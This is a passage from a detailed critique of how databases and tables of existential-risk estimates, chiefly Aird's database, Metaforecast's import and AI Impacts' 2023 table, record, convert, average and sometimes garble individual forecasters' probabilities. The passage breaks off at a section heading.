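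The slideshow that Aird mentioned is probably *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, which is unsigned and uses the nuclear database as its example. The faults it lists in existing collections include mixing different events and time horizons, giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones, and summarising with the arithmetic mean alone. It proposes using stated assumptions to convert the estimates into many estimates of a few key quantities, such as the chance of any nuclear conflict per year. It also suggests weights for the sources and several kinds of average.

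The 2020 database shows why a common unit would help. Its nuclear section includes two versions of Denkenberger's model, his own and an adaptation by Anders Sandberg. Both give a loss per year, while the estimates above them cover about a century. The last column uses the constant-risk formula.

| Estimator | Value cell | Period | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | ~0.1% | By 2120 | 0.1% |
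| 2008 survey | 1% | By 2100 | 1.1% |
| Sandberg's adaptation | ~0.051% | Per year | 5.0% |
| Denkenberger | ~0.29% | Per year | 25.2% |

Someone who compares only the value cells would think that Denkenberger's estimate is about three times Ord's and that Sandberg's version is half of Ord's. Over a century, Denkenberger's figure is about 250 times Ord's and Sandberg's is about 50 times Ord's. The comparison is still rough, because the two models measure the expected loss of humanity's long-term potential, and a nuclear war might destroy only part of it.

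The choice of average matters too. Five other rows in the same block give values for roughly a century: 1% from the 2008 survey, about 1% from Turchin, at least 0.3% from 80,000 Hours, 0.1% from Ord and 0.005% from Pamlin and Armstrong. If we take these as exact, the arithmetic mean is 0.48%, the median is 0.3% and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 0.17%. A collator who reports only the arithmetic mean gives a figure nearly three times the geometric mean.

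Weighting estimates would address a concern that Aird's colleague David Kristoffersson raised in April 2020, that poor estimates might swamp better ones. It would also make the collator partly an estimator, because someone has to decide how much weight each source deserves. This may already have happened with the nuclear database. In August 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the results of its 2022 existential risk tournament with earlier forecasts of nuclear extinction and similar outcomes. The highest figure in the comparison is "Aird 2021", at 1.58%, followed by the 2008 survey at 1%.

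The institute describes the 1.58% as an extrapolated median, so it probably summarizes figures in the nuclear database and is not Aird's own opinion. The 2008 survey, Ord, and Pamlin and Armstrong also have separate rows in the comparison. If the nuclear database includes their estimates, as the 2020 one does, the institute's readers see those opinions twice.

The slides list ways such a collection might do harm. One is anchoring, though in 2020 Aird had offered the database partly as a remedy for it. Others are overstating agreement between estimates that aren't independent, and the reputational harm of taking seriously the offhand forecasts of "random bloggers and cranks".

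Aird later left nuclear risk research to help manage an AI governance team. The cover sheet of the original database gives its last update as 1 May 2023. Aird says there that the nuclear database shows most of the improvements he has in mind, and he offers to replace his version with a link if someone makes a better one.

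## How the community database records loose, conditional and changed estimates

Aird included some figures that their authors had hedged heavily, others that hold only if something else happens, and a few that had already changed. People are likely to copy the value cell and skip the notes, so their understanding of such an entry depends on where he put the qualification.

### Loose figures

Paul Christiano gave his 10% in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. In the May 2020 copy it sits between Rohin Shah's 5% and Buck Shlegeris's 50%, which are both chances of a catastrophe. Christiano was estimating something else. As Aird words the entry, it is the amount by which the risk of failing to align AI, in a narrow sense of "align", reduces the expected value of the future. That kind of loss is a probability multiplied by a severity:

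expected loss = P(failure) × share of the future's value lost, given failure

An expected loss of 10% could mean a 10% chance of losing everything, a 20% chance of losing half, or a 50% chance of losing a fifth. In the last case, failure is as likely as not, but it might not count as an existential catastrophe because most of humanity's potential would survive. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half of the future's value, then an expected loss of 10% means the probability of one is below 20% and could be zero.

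Aird correctly describes the quantity in the column for what the estimator was estimating, but the value column shows only three percentages. Christiano's later figures make it easier to mistake lost value for a probability. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he still spoke of the future being 10% or 20% worse, whereas the 10–20% that TechRadar later quoted was his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

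Christiano's warning that he had made the number up is in the notes. The same goes for the caveats on three other loose figures.

| Estimator | Value cell | What is in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2019 | ~10% | He made it up and would give a different number if asked again |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | 50, 40, or 33% | He said it in an interview, and it "fluctuates a lot" |
| James Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | He did not want readers to take it very seriously |
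| Peter McIntyre, 2016 | 0.6–6% | Aird multiplied two of McIntyre's numbers and may have misread him |

The three numbers in Armstrong's cell appear without an explanation of how they differ. According to Aird's notes, Armstrong first gave humanity a two-in-three chance of surviving AI, then adjusted this to 50% for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and said he would give 60% for AI in general. Aird subtracted each figure from 100% to get the chance of not surviving. The 33% therefore comes from an estimate Armstrong had already replaced, while the 50% and the 40% are for different kinds of AI. Averaging the three gives 41%, which doesn't answer any question Armstrong considered.

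Armstrong also appears in the same block as co-author, with Dennis Pamlin, of the 2015 report that puts the chance of AI causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse within 100 years at 0–10%. His lowest figure from 2014 is more than three times the top of that range. He may have changed his mind or compromised with Pamlin. But the 2014 figures also sound conditional, as if he were giving humanity's chances once superintelligent AI exists. If so, a 50% chance of not surviving such an AI is consistent with a 10% risk overall, provided he saw a one-in-five chance of it arriving within the century. Aird put the 2014 row on the main sheet, where readers would take it as unconditional.

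Fodor's 0.05% for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's 10%, the estimate he was responding to, and leaves out misuse of AI and competition between powerful AI systems. His 0.0002% for engineered pandemics is 15,000 times lower than Ord's 3%, but it covers only extinction. Aird copied the same warning into the notes for both estimates. Fodor gave the numbers largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord, so the ratios may reflect what he meant better than the numbers do.

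McIntyre, who wrote about nuclear security for 80,000 Hours, did not himself give the range of 0.6–6% listed under his name. Aird multiplied 2–20%, presumably McIntyre's chance of a significant nuclear war, by 30%, presumably the share of humanity's potential that such a war would destroy:

0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

McIntyre's estimate covered 200 years, though Aird suspected that was a typo for 100. If 200 is correct and the risk is constant, the range for one century is about 0.3–3%. Aird also calculated Roman Duda's 0.1–2% for climate change, by multiplying 0.5–10% by about 20%. Both calculations are reasonable readings of the articles, but they are Aird's, and only people who read the notes will know that.

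Some caveats appear in the value cell rather than in the notes. Ord guessed that something like a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Aird's value cell gives this as about 1.7 percentage points, followed by Ord's words, so readers can see at once how the figure was calculated. The cell for one of Shah's estimates includes his remark that he had "way more uncertainty" about it than about the others.

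In one case even the number is ambiguous. Christiano also estimated how much "really nailing" some portion of AI safety work could improve the expected value of the future, and the cell contains "0.05". Aird says at the front of the spreadsheet that he converted everything to percentages, which would make this 0.05%. It is more likely a proportion, meaning 5%, which is half of the 10% that Christiano thought was at stake.

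### Shah's estimates of catastrophe

The database has three estimates of existential catastrophe from Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The main sheet lists about 5%. The conditional sheet lists about 10% without additional intervention by longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future) and about 70% if there is a discontinuous takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in what AI can do.

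The 10% comes from a conversation with AI Impacts in August 2019. Bergal, in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported that Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. In the comments, Wei Dai complained that the 90% had three different descriptions. Shah chose the narrowest, that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". By this he meant an AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. He was not counting, for example, an AI that serves the values of a small group at everyone else's expense.

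Aird kept that restriction when he worded the event, but replaced "human extinction", the term in the description Shah had chosen, with "existential catastrophe". The new term covers more outcomes, though Shah's later comments make the change defensible. Shah accepted that a conflict of this kind could end in an existentially bad outcome without killing everyone, and said the chance of that had to be at most 10% to be consistent with his earlier estimates.

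The 5% has a weaker basis. Shah produced it in a reply to Aird, to show that he and Ord didn't disagree much. He started from his 10% without longtermists and supposed, for the sake of the comparison, that their work could halve the risk:

0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

Shah then compared his 1 in 20 with Ord's 1 in 5 if people develop human-level AI this century. He considered the fourfold difference small given how uncertain they both were. He later told Aird that the 1 in 20 was even more made up than the 1 in 10. So by putting unconditional figures on the main sheet, Aird gave more prominence to the estimate that Shah had thought about less.

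It is also doubtful whether the 5% was Shah's overall view. Aird records in the notes that Shah described the figure as his opinion before updating on other people's views.

The 10% is also loose enough that it could have been 5%. Shah told Bergal's readers that at another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%. That puts the risk without longtermists anywhere from 5% to 20%. He added that, judging by their numbers, he seemed to disagree strongly with the philosopher Will MacAskill, although they agreed on most things except how to add up the considerations. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who also said 90%.

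The 70% can serve as a check on the other two. If it, like the 10%, assumes no help from longtermists, then sudden takeoffs with probability q contribute 0.7 × q to the 10% total, so q can't be more than one in seven, or about 14%. That fits with Shah's reasons for optimism, since he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct problems along the way. A list that gave only the 70% would make Shah, one of the better-known optimists, look pessimistic.

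### Conditions that are hard to pin down

The climate scientist Luke Oman's figure is harder to sort. In 2012 he put the probability of a global human population of zero "resulting from" a particular nuclear scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the scenario, which comes from a 2007 paper he co-wrote, burning cities put 150 million tonnes of black carbon into the air. Oman could have meant the chance of extinction if the scenario happened, or the chance that it happens and causes extinction. Aird thought the first more likely and put the row on the conditional sheet, though he wasn't sure and said the full context doesn't make it much clearer.

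Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century is 5%, as Ord estimates, and every such war would produce that much black carbon. If Oman's range is conditional, the chance of extinction by this route is 5% of that range, or 0.00005–0.0005%. If it is unconditional, the chance is 0.001–0.01%, twenty times higher.

If Oman's estimate is read as conditional, it is also no more than 1/200 of Ord's 2% estimate for the end of human potential after a full-scale war. Some of that gap exists because Ord's estimate, unlike Oman's, includes a world in which scattered survivors never rebuild civilisation.

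Some of Ord's conditions are also unclear. He put the risk at one in three under "business as usual", twice his unconditional estimate of one in six. Aird at first left out the conditional figure. Shah's conditional estimate is also twice his unconditional one, so both men assume that the effort they expect will halve the risk. But Ord was imagining a world that mostly goes on ignoring the dangers, whereas Shah was imagining one without action from longtermists. Aird couldn't tell whether Shah meant that longtermists would do nothing at all or nothing beyond what they were already doing. According to Shah, Ord generally preferred to avoid such conditions but had liked the one about longtermists when they discussed it.

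Some conditional estimates are on the main sheet because Aird recorded them as differences. If Ord's total is 16.7% and a guarantee against war between the great powers would lower it by 1.7 percentage points, his estimate conditional on no such war is 15%. The 15% would have gone on the conditional sheet, but the 1.7-point difference is on the main sheet under "Miscellaneous".

### The same assumption in two surveys

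Two surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test of the sorting, because their questions were almost the same. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a mean probability of 18% that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be extremely bad, and Aird put this estimate on the conditional sheet. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a median of 5% for much the same outcome, and Aird put that estimate on the main sheet as unconditional.

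Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The question Grace and colleagues used, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives in full, begins with the same assumption. By Aird's own rule, both figures belong on the conditional sheet.

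| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | 2012–2013 | May–June 2016 |
| Assumption | HLMI exists at some point | HLMI exists at some point |
| What HLMI can do | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Worst outcome offered | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) |
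| Figure in the database | 18% (mean) | 5% (median) |
| Sheet | Conditional | Main |

The mistake probably comes from the paper by Grace and colleagues, which describes the question as asking whether HLMI would have a positive or negative impact over the long run and leaves out the assumption. Aird put that paper's figure on the wrong sheet even though, by his own account, he had properly read the paper. He put Müller and Bostrom's figure on the right sheet. He had not properly read their paper and knew the figure second-hand, but the appendix by Beard and colleagues quotes their question, including the word "Assume".

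The second-hand row repeats an error from the appendix. In the appendix's version of the question, as Aird quotes it, HLMI stands for "Human Level Machine Intelligence", and Aird used the same expansion in his description of the event. Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it was elusive and put some people off.

Moving the 5% to the conditional sheet would make little difference without a deadline, since someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing would convert it to an unconditional 4.5%. The missing deadline matters more because most of the neighbouring rows run to 2100 or 2120. Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. Multiplying that by the 5% gives roughly a 2.5% chance of a disaster caused by HLMI that arrives in that time, though the disaster might come later. In the database, their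 5% is directly below the 5% from the 2008 survey, which covers only extinction, has a deadline of 2100 and is not conditional on such AI existing.

The 18% is a mean and the 5% is a median, so the gap between them is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. If ten people answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 92%, their median would be 5% and their mean 18%, so one group could have produced both figures. Aird identifies the 18% as a mean in his notes, but neither the cells nor the notes identify the 5% as a median.

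Müller and Bostrom's mean also depends heavily on whom they asked. It was 18% and 24% among participants in two sets of conferences they had organised or hosted, but 6% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 8% among the most cited authors in AI. The conference participants provided 115 of the 170 responses. If all respondents answered this question, the mean for the other 55 was about 7%, not far from Grace and colleagues' 5%.

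The dates could also mislead readers. Aird's column allows either the year an estimate was made or the year it was published, and for these surveys he entered the publication years, 2016 and 2017. The respondents gave their answers three or more years apart, but the recorded dates make the figure appear to fall from 18% to 5% in a single year.

### Which figures help with a decision

In the exchange with Aird over which figures to act on, ofer granted that unconditional figures help people rank dangers, but thought they do so indirectly. In ofer's view, someone who learns that AI is far riskier than engineered pandemics will change plans because the news also raises their estimate of the risk from AI if nobody makes more effort to reduce it.

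Aird, replying as MichaelA, said he would find it most useful to have both the total risk this century if the effective altruism community does nothing about it and the total if a decent fraction of its members devote their careers to it. He was more interested in what happens if people do more than he expects than in what happens if they do less.

Shah's numbers show why the choice of comparison matters. Aird asked him how far a surprisingly large effort by longtermists would reduce the risk, and Shah guessed it might fall to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30.

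| Effort by longtermists | Shah's risk from AI | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| As much as he expects | 5% | −5 points |
| Surprisingly much | 3.3–4% | −1 to −1.7 points |

If Alice tells Bob that the risk is 10% unless people act, he may well take it more seriously, as ofer suspected. But he might also think he can help remove five percentage points of risk that Shah expects other people to remove anyway. The last row seems the better guide for someone deciding whether to join in, although Shah warned that all of these numbers were heavily anchored on his first estimate of 1 in 10.

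In May 2020, none of the database's six conditional rows was for a scenario with more effort than the estimator expected. The closest entries are in a block at the end of the main sheet, on how various actions might reduce risk. They are Christiano's estimates of what safety work could add, which he called very made up, and the 80,000 Hours figure for spending $100 billion, which may have been only an illustration. So the entries most relevant to ofer's point are among the loosest in the database.

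### Changed figures

Shah raised his estimates in the same comment thread where he had given the 5%. He had become more pessimistic about worlds with a sudden takeoff, and thought this should maybe add about five percentage points to his estimate without longtermists and about four to his unconditional one. Aird asked whether that meant he had gone from 5% to 9%, in which case people might have to stop citing him as an optimist. Shah replied to the remark about optimism and did not dispute the 9%.

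Aird left the value cell at about 5% and wrote in the notes that he thought Shah had updated to about 9% in 2020. He did the same on the conditional sheet, leaving the cell at about 10% and putting about 15% in the notes. The main-sheet row is dated 2020, so the date doesn't show that the figure is outdated. Anyone comparing value cells would conclude that Ord's estimate, at 10%, was twice Shah's, when by then the two were almost the same.

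Aird may have hesitated because Shah never wrote "9%" himself. But the 5% was hardly firmer, since Shah had reached it by assuming that longtermists halve the risk. A cell with "~5%, later perhaps ~9%" would have been just as cautious and harder to misread. The revision also lowers the share of the risk that longtermists seem to remove, from half to 40% (6 points out of 15).

Aird handled a change in Armstrong's estimate differently. By March 2021 the database had a separate row for a 2020 estimate in which Armstrong put the risk from AI at roughly 5–30%, depending on how one phrases the problem. Aird kept the 2014 row and added a comment that its figures were notably higher. He thought either Armstrong had become somewhat more optimistic or at least one of the estimates did not reflect a stable belief. This method seems better, because readers can see both figures and their dates without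 opening the notes.

Sometimes an estimator knows that a figure is out of date but has no replacement. Shlegeris gave a 30% chance that good, competitive methods for aligning AI would exist by the time they mattered, but said he hadn't written these numbers down since changing his mind about many of their inputs. Aird listed the estimate as "~30%" on his third sheet and quoted this caveat in the notes.

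Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, but the Metaculus row records the median and mean as of 3 July 2019, more than nine months before Aird announced the database. That date is in the row's notes, but the date cell is empty.

In the May 2020 copy, Aird marks no entry as withdrawn by its author. The nearest case is Armstrong's 33%, which Aird listed even though Armstrong replaced it within the same interview. Someone on the list may still have disowned a figure, since Aird would have known only if he came across the retraction or a commenter told him. He invited people to point out estimates he had misinterpreted, but the layout has no field for whether an estimator still stands by a number. If someone did withdraw one, Aird could delete the row, but readers who had seen the figure elsewhere would not learn that it had been withdrawn. He could instead keep the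 row and explain the withdrawal in the notes, but the number would remain in the value cell.

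## Copies and data feeds made from the database, 2020 to 2022

Many cells in Aird's database hold a range, a lower bound or more than one number. People can read these entries row by row, but they can't average or sort a column that contains "Probably at or above 3%". Two surviving reworked versions of the database, the annotated copy dated 20 May 2020 and a March 2021 data feed for a search tool, replace such cells with single numbers. The annotated copy's extra columns may be later than its date.

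### Averaging the total-risk rows

In the copy of Aird's spreadsheet, the annotator used the constant-risk formula to convert eight of the twelve rows for total risk to a risk per century.

| Estimator | Probability entered | Years | Risk per century | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 17% | 100 | 17.00% | 1 |
| 2008 survey | 19% | 92 | 20.47% | 10 |
| Will MacAskill | 1% | 80 | 1.25% | 1 |
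| John Leslie | 30% | 500 | 6.89% | 1 |
| Martin Rees | 50% | 97 | 51.06% | 1 |
| Metaculus | 1% | 80 | 1.25% | 3 |
| Willard Wells | 0.35% | 1 | 29.57% | 1 |
| Fergus Simpson | 0.2% | 1 | 18.14% | 1 |

Below the block, the annotator gives a mean of 18.20% and a median of 17.57%. Neither uses the quality weights, which would give the 2008 survey 10 of the 19 points. Weighting would change the mean only slightly, to 17.5%, because the survey's figure is close to the others' average, but the median would become the survey's figure of 20.47%. The annotator doesn't explain the weights. The survey may have received 10 points because it combines several people's answers, but Metaculus does that too and received 3.

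The other four rows drop out. Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity avoids every catastrophe and fulfils its potential has no converted value, and the other three rows show a spreadsheet error because the annotator entered a question mark for the number of years. The question mark seems fair for J. Richard Gott and Nick Bostrom, since neither row gives a period that fits the formula. The third row, from Ben Todd or his organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an extinction risk "in the next century" of probably 3% or more. The annotator could have entered 3% and 100 years, and did treat Leslie's lower bound that way.

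Two of the eight rows that did count are doubtful for a different reason, because they may not estimate extinction or existential catastrophe. Rees, an astronomer, put the odds that "our present civilization" survives the century at no better than fifty-fifty, but civilization could collapse and later recover. The annotator also entered his chance of survival as a risk, which didn't change the number only because it was 50%. Simpson's figure of 0.2% a year seems, from the note beside it, to be about global catastrophe.

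The Metaculus cell contained a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, and the annotator chose the median. The mean, 8% over 80 years, converts to 9.9% per century.

In an unsigned remark just above the averages, the writer declines to report the *Stern Review*'s number because "it was not actually meant as an estimate". Either Aird or the annotator could have written this. The data feed that NunoSempere made from the database has no row for Stern either, so Aird's database probably never had one.

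Leaving out Stern's figure seems right. The opening post of the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* describes it as an upper-bound modelling assumption, but then treats it as a 9.5% chance of extinction over the next hundred years. The poster had been telling people the risk was about 10%, or 5–19%, partly on that basis.

Each of these decisions changes the average:

| Change to the eight rows | Mean | Median |
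|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Add Todd's 3% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| Add Stern's 9.5% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Use the Metaculus mean | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Leave out Rees and Simpson | 12.7% | 11.9% |

The last change matters most, lowering both averages by about a third. It is also the only one that requires reading what each estimate is about. Even after this change, the remaining six estimates mix extinction with existential catastrophe.

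The result also depends on whether the annual risks are averaged before or after they are converted to risks over a century. The annotator also gives a mean annual risk of 0.22%, which compounds to about 20% over a century. Converting each of the same eight rows first and then averaging gives 18.2%.

### What Metaforecast imported

Metaforecast is a free tool for searching predictions from many forecasting sites at once. When Sempere and Gooen announced it in *Introducing Metaforecast* (2021), it had about 2,100 active questions, more than half from Metaculus. Their list of sources did not yet include Aird's database, but they thought they might later look for probabilities in books and on Twitter.

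Nuño Sempere, who led the project, keeps its code and data in a public repository under the name NunoSempere. By 11:57 on 16 March 2021, the repository contained entries from Aird's database, under a source called "X-risk estimates". Sempere edited these entries three times in about the next half hour.

The feed had 91 entries that day. Judging by their order, 38 came from Aird's main sheet, 16 from the conditional sheet and 37 from the third sheet. Aird had added to the last two since May 2020, when each had six rows. The third sheet, meant for less extreme outcomes, now included the 2008 survey's 98% chance that wars kill at least a million people before 2100, and two people's estimates of the chance that a government will build the first human-level AI. Sempere's raw file gives each entry a category, such as "Total risk/conditional", but the finished feed doesn't, so anyone who filters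 by source gets all 91 entries as "X-risk estimates".

The feed also lacks the main sheet's sections on nuclear war, climate change and natural risks, perhaps because Sempere had not got to them. In the file that accompanies Sempere (2021), in *Fixed typos*, the entries go straight from nanotechnology to the conditional estimates.

This splits up estimates that belong together. The feed has Ord's 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and his 2% for such a war ending humanity's potential, but not his 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Someone who searched for Ord on nuclear war and trusted the source name might mistake the 5% for his estimate of existential risk, which is fifty times lower.

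The economist Bryan Caplan's figures have the same gap. He estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. The feed has four conditional versions of this estimate, ranging from 0.1%, if the number of independent countries does not decrease, to 25%, if it decreases to one. His unconditional estimate of 5% appears only in the notes to those entries.

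### Two stars for everyone

Metaforecast rates each question from one to five stars, depending on the site, the number of forecasts and, for prediction markets, the money available for trading. Sempere and Gooen based the ratings on the judgment of volunteers who knew the forecasting sites, because there was too little data on past accuracy. They hoped to make the ratings less subjective as track records built up.

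Every entry from Aird's database has two stars, and the fields for the number of forecasts and forecasters are blank. Ben Garfinkel's one-line answer on a forum therefore gets the same rating as the 2008 survey and any question on the betting site PredictIt. A track record is unlikely to improve these ratings, since most of the questions run to 2100 or later and no one would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction.

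The uniform two-star rating is low, which at least reflects how little anyone knows about the accuracy of these estimates. But it is odd for Metaculus figures, because Metaforecast also takes active questions directly from that site and gives four stars to those with more than 300 forecasts. The extinction question is therefore probably in Metaforecast twice, once with the current forecast and once with an old figure that came through Aird.

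### One probability per cell

Metaforecast's format requires a "Yes" and a "No" that add up to 100%, so every cell had to become a single probability. The script in NunoSempere's repository copies that probability from the raw file, where somebody had already entered it.

| Estimator | Aird's cell | "Yes" in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Todd or 80,000 Hours | Probably at or above 3% | 3% |
| Metaculus | Median: 1%. Mean: 8% | 8% |
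| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | 50, 40, or 33% | 40% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.0000016% to 0.008% a year | 0.004% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 33–50% | 4,150%, then 41.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | ~0.1–1% | 5.5% |
| Paul Christiano | ~10% | 1% |

The feed treats lower bounds as point estimates, so it includes Todd's row at 3%, although the annotated copy left that row out. For Metaculus, Sempere used the mean, while the annotator had used the median. Both numbers were in the same cell, and one is eight times the other.

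The feed replaced ranges with their midpoints. This makes little difference when a range is narrow, but the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for pandemics is 5,000 times the bottom. The midpoint of a range that wide is about half the top, whatever the bottom is. The geometric mean of their range is about 0.00011% a year, roughly a thirty-fifth of the figure in the feed.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had said in an interview that 33% and 50% were the two obvious numbers to pick and that he would guess somewhere in between. The feed replaced this range with a single, more precise figure, which it first gave as a probability of 41.5 (4,150%), with −4,050% for "No". Sempere corrected it to 41.5% at 12:29 that day.

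Two similar errors remained after the correction. The feed lists Garfinkel's estimate as 5.5%, ten times the 0.55% midpoint of his range, and Christiano's as 1%, a tenth of the 10% in Aird's database. As a result, Garfinkel's figure is five and a half times Christiano's in the feed, while in the database Christiano's is about 18 times Garfinkel's midpoint. Sempere probably noticed Tallinn's entry because a probability cannot be negative. Both 5.5% and 1% look plausible, so a reader would have to compare them with the original wording to find the errors.

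Christiano's figure shouldn't have a "Yes", because it measures lost value rather than the chance of an event. In some entries, "Yes" means a good outcome. In Rees's entry it means that civilization survives, in one of Ord's it means that humanity fulfils its potential, and in one from Ozzie Gooen, who helped build Metaforecast, it means that sentient life lasts for billions of years.

A program that averaged "Yes" over the feed's 13 total-risk entries would get 17.6%. This almost matches the annotated copy's median, but only by coincidence, since the average mixes probabilities of survival with probabilities of extinction, and annual risks with a risk over five centuries.

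Conditional entries lost less in copying. Most of their titles include the condition, because Aird had put it in his description of the event. The title for Müller and Bostrom's 18% estimate, for example, still includes "assuming Human Level Machine Intelligence will at some point exist". Aird's uncertainty about whether Luke Oman's extinction estimate is conditional also remains, but only in the description.

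### Where the caveats went

Sempere's feed combines Aird's original wording and notes in a description field, which includes Ord's and Christiano's warnings about their own numbers. For Garfinkel and Christiano, the description begins with the correct figure, so readers who read it can catch the mistake.

At 12:14, NunoSempere removed the original figure from 44 descriptions where it only repeated the probability. That was reasonable, but it left entries without notes, including MacAskill's, with no description. The spreadsheet version of the feed has no column for the estimator, so his row contains only the title "Existential risk in the 21st century", a 1% probability, two stars and a link to a podcast. The other version includes his name and an approximate year.

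An offhand remark can also look more important after an import. On a podcast, the interviewer asked the environmental writer Mark Lynas how much warming would bring a 10% chance of society collapsing. Lynas remarked that the interviewer wanted to put him on the spot, then gave chances for two to six degrees. The feed has five separate entries from this answer, ranging from 10% to 97%. Each entry quotes the exchange in full, but a list of search results would show his one quick reply as five forecasts.

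In the 12:29 edit to the Metaculus entry, Sempere replaced Aird's note that the figures dated from July 2019 with the site's own introduction to the question. He also changed the mean in the text to 7% and the year to 2021 but left the probability at 8%, which makes the entry confusing. The introduction adds a useful warning that the 2008 survey may have sampled "one extreme tail" of opinion, because people who think extinction likely are the ones who attend such conferences. It also includes a request that forecasters ignore how little Metaculus points will be worth if humanity dies out.

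Other tools used Metaforecast's data, including Elicit, a research tool that could search it. A commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggested that Aird use Elicit to look for more estimates. After the import, such a search could have returned Aird's own entries, and he would have had to recognise them to avoid counting them twice.

By 2022 other programs could query Metaforecast directly and choose which fields to fetch. Unless someone had corrected Garfinkel's entry by then, a program that fetched titles and probabilities but not descriptions would have received the incorrect 5.5% without the "~0.1-1%" given in the description.

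## The AI Impacts table of 2023: one column for two questions

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* is a wiki page, mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, with a table made for people to read rather than for programs to query. It draws heavily on Aird's database and was last edited on 1 December 2023. A notice at the top says that the page is an early draft that is very incomplete and may contain errors.

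The table has 25 rows for 15 people. Heninger limited it to individuals working in AI safety and to very bad outcomes from AI, so it has no rows for pandemics, nuclear war or surveys. AI Impacts lists survey results on a separate page, *AI Risk Surveys*, which includes details such as how many people replied. One survey there went to about 117 people, of whom 44 answered. Another asked researchers in AI safety and governance which disaster scenarios they found most likely, but did not try to estimate the probability of those disasters.

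Keeping surveys apart seems sensible, since a median of many answers differs from one person's guess. But the individuals who remain probably chose their field because the risk worried them. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a March 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the average person working in AI alignment at about 30% and the median machine learning researcher at 5–10%. AI Impacts' table gives a similar average for people in the field. The current best guesses it marks, one per person, have a mean of 30% and a median of 19%, using the midpoints of ranges.

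Each row gives the person, the year, what they were estimating, the probability, the source, and an entry under "Most Recent?" The table omits Aird's notes column and the caveats he had quoted there from Christiano, Fodor and others.

AI Impacts instead put one warning above the table. It says that many of the estimators expressed "Knightian uncertainty", which usually means uncertainty too deep for a reliable probability. Some had said that their number changes from day to day, others that it was quick and dirty. AI Impacts therefore advises readers to treat the figures as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". It names Grace, Carlsmith, Wildeford, Soares and Christiano "and others", so readers can't tell which of the other ten the warning covers. The warning is also lost if someone copies the table without the text above it.

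Some of the event descriptions are better than Aird's and some are worse. Aird explained only in his notes that Fodor's 0.05% covers a single route to catastrophe, while the new table puts the route in the description: unaligned AI "usurps and establishes permanent dominance over humanity". But it describes Ord's conditional 20% as the chance that humanity "does not survive and is in charge of our future", which is impossible if taken literally.

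The AI Impacts table records Armstrong's three answers from 2014 as a range, 0.33–0.5, for the chance that humanity does not survive artificial superintelligence. But he gave only the 50% figure for superintelligence, and he had already replaced the 33%.

### What a "No" means

According to AI Impacts, the last column records whether the figure is the person's most recent public estimate that the collators know of and whether it is the person's best guess "as opposed to a conditional estimate". A figure can meet one condition without the other, but a "Yes" requires both.

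| | Best guess | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Yes: Ord, 2020, 10% | No: Shah, 2021, 33–70% |
| Superseded | No: Carlsmith, 2021, 5% | No: Shah, 2019, 10% |

Ten rows have a "No". Four have it because the person later gave another figure, five because the figure depends on a condition, and Shah's 10% from 2019 for both reasons. The column doesn't show which reason applies.

Shah's newest estimate in the table, from 2021, is a 33–70% chance of human extinction if literally no one tries to address the problems with AI. The table marks this estimate "No" under "Most Recent?" and marks his 5% from 2020 "Yes". A reader relying on that column would conclude that Shah had lowered his estimate from 33–70% to 5%, when the two figures answer different questions and the larger one came later.

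Knowing which figure is conditional also lets a reader work out things the estimator didn't state. Andrew Critch gave 80% for humanity not surviving the next 50 years, and more than 90% for the same outcome without a major international effort to regulate AI. Let r be his probability that such an effort happens. The part of his 80% that comes from worlds without one is at least 0.9 × (1 − r), and it can't exceed the whole:

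0.9 × (1 − r) ≤ 0.8, so r ≥ 1/9

Critch must therefore give regulation at least an 11% chance. The calculation would be meaningless if the 90% had been an earlier opinion that he later revised, which a "No" could equally mean.

Filtering the column on "Yes" leaves exactly one row for each person, which was probably its purpose. The filter hardly changes the averages. The mean is 32% and the median 20% over all 25 rows, against 30% and 19% over the fifteen that remain, because the removed rows happen to lie on both sides of the middle. But combining two questions in one column gives readers a worse picture of individuals' estimates, which separate columns for the date and the condition would have prevented.

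### Is the "Yes" right?

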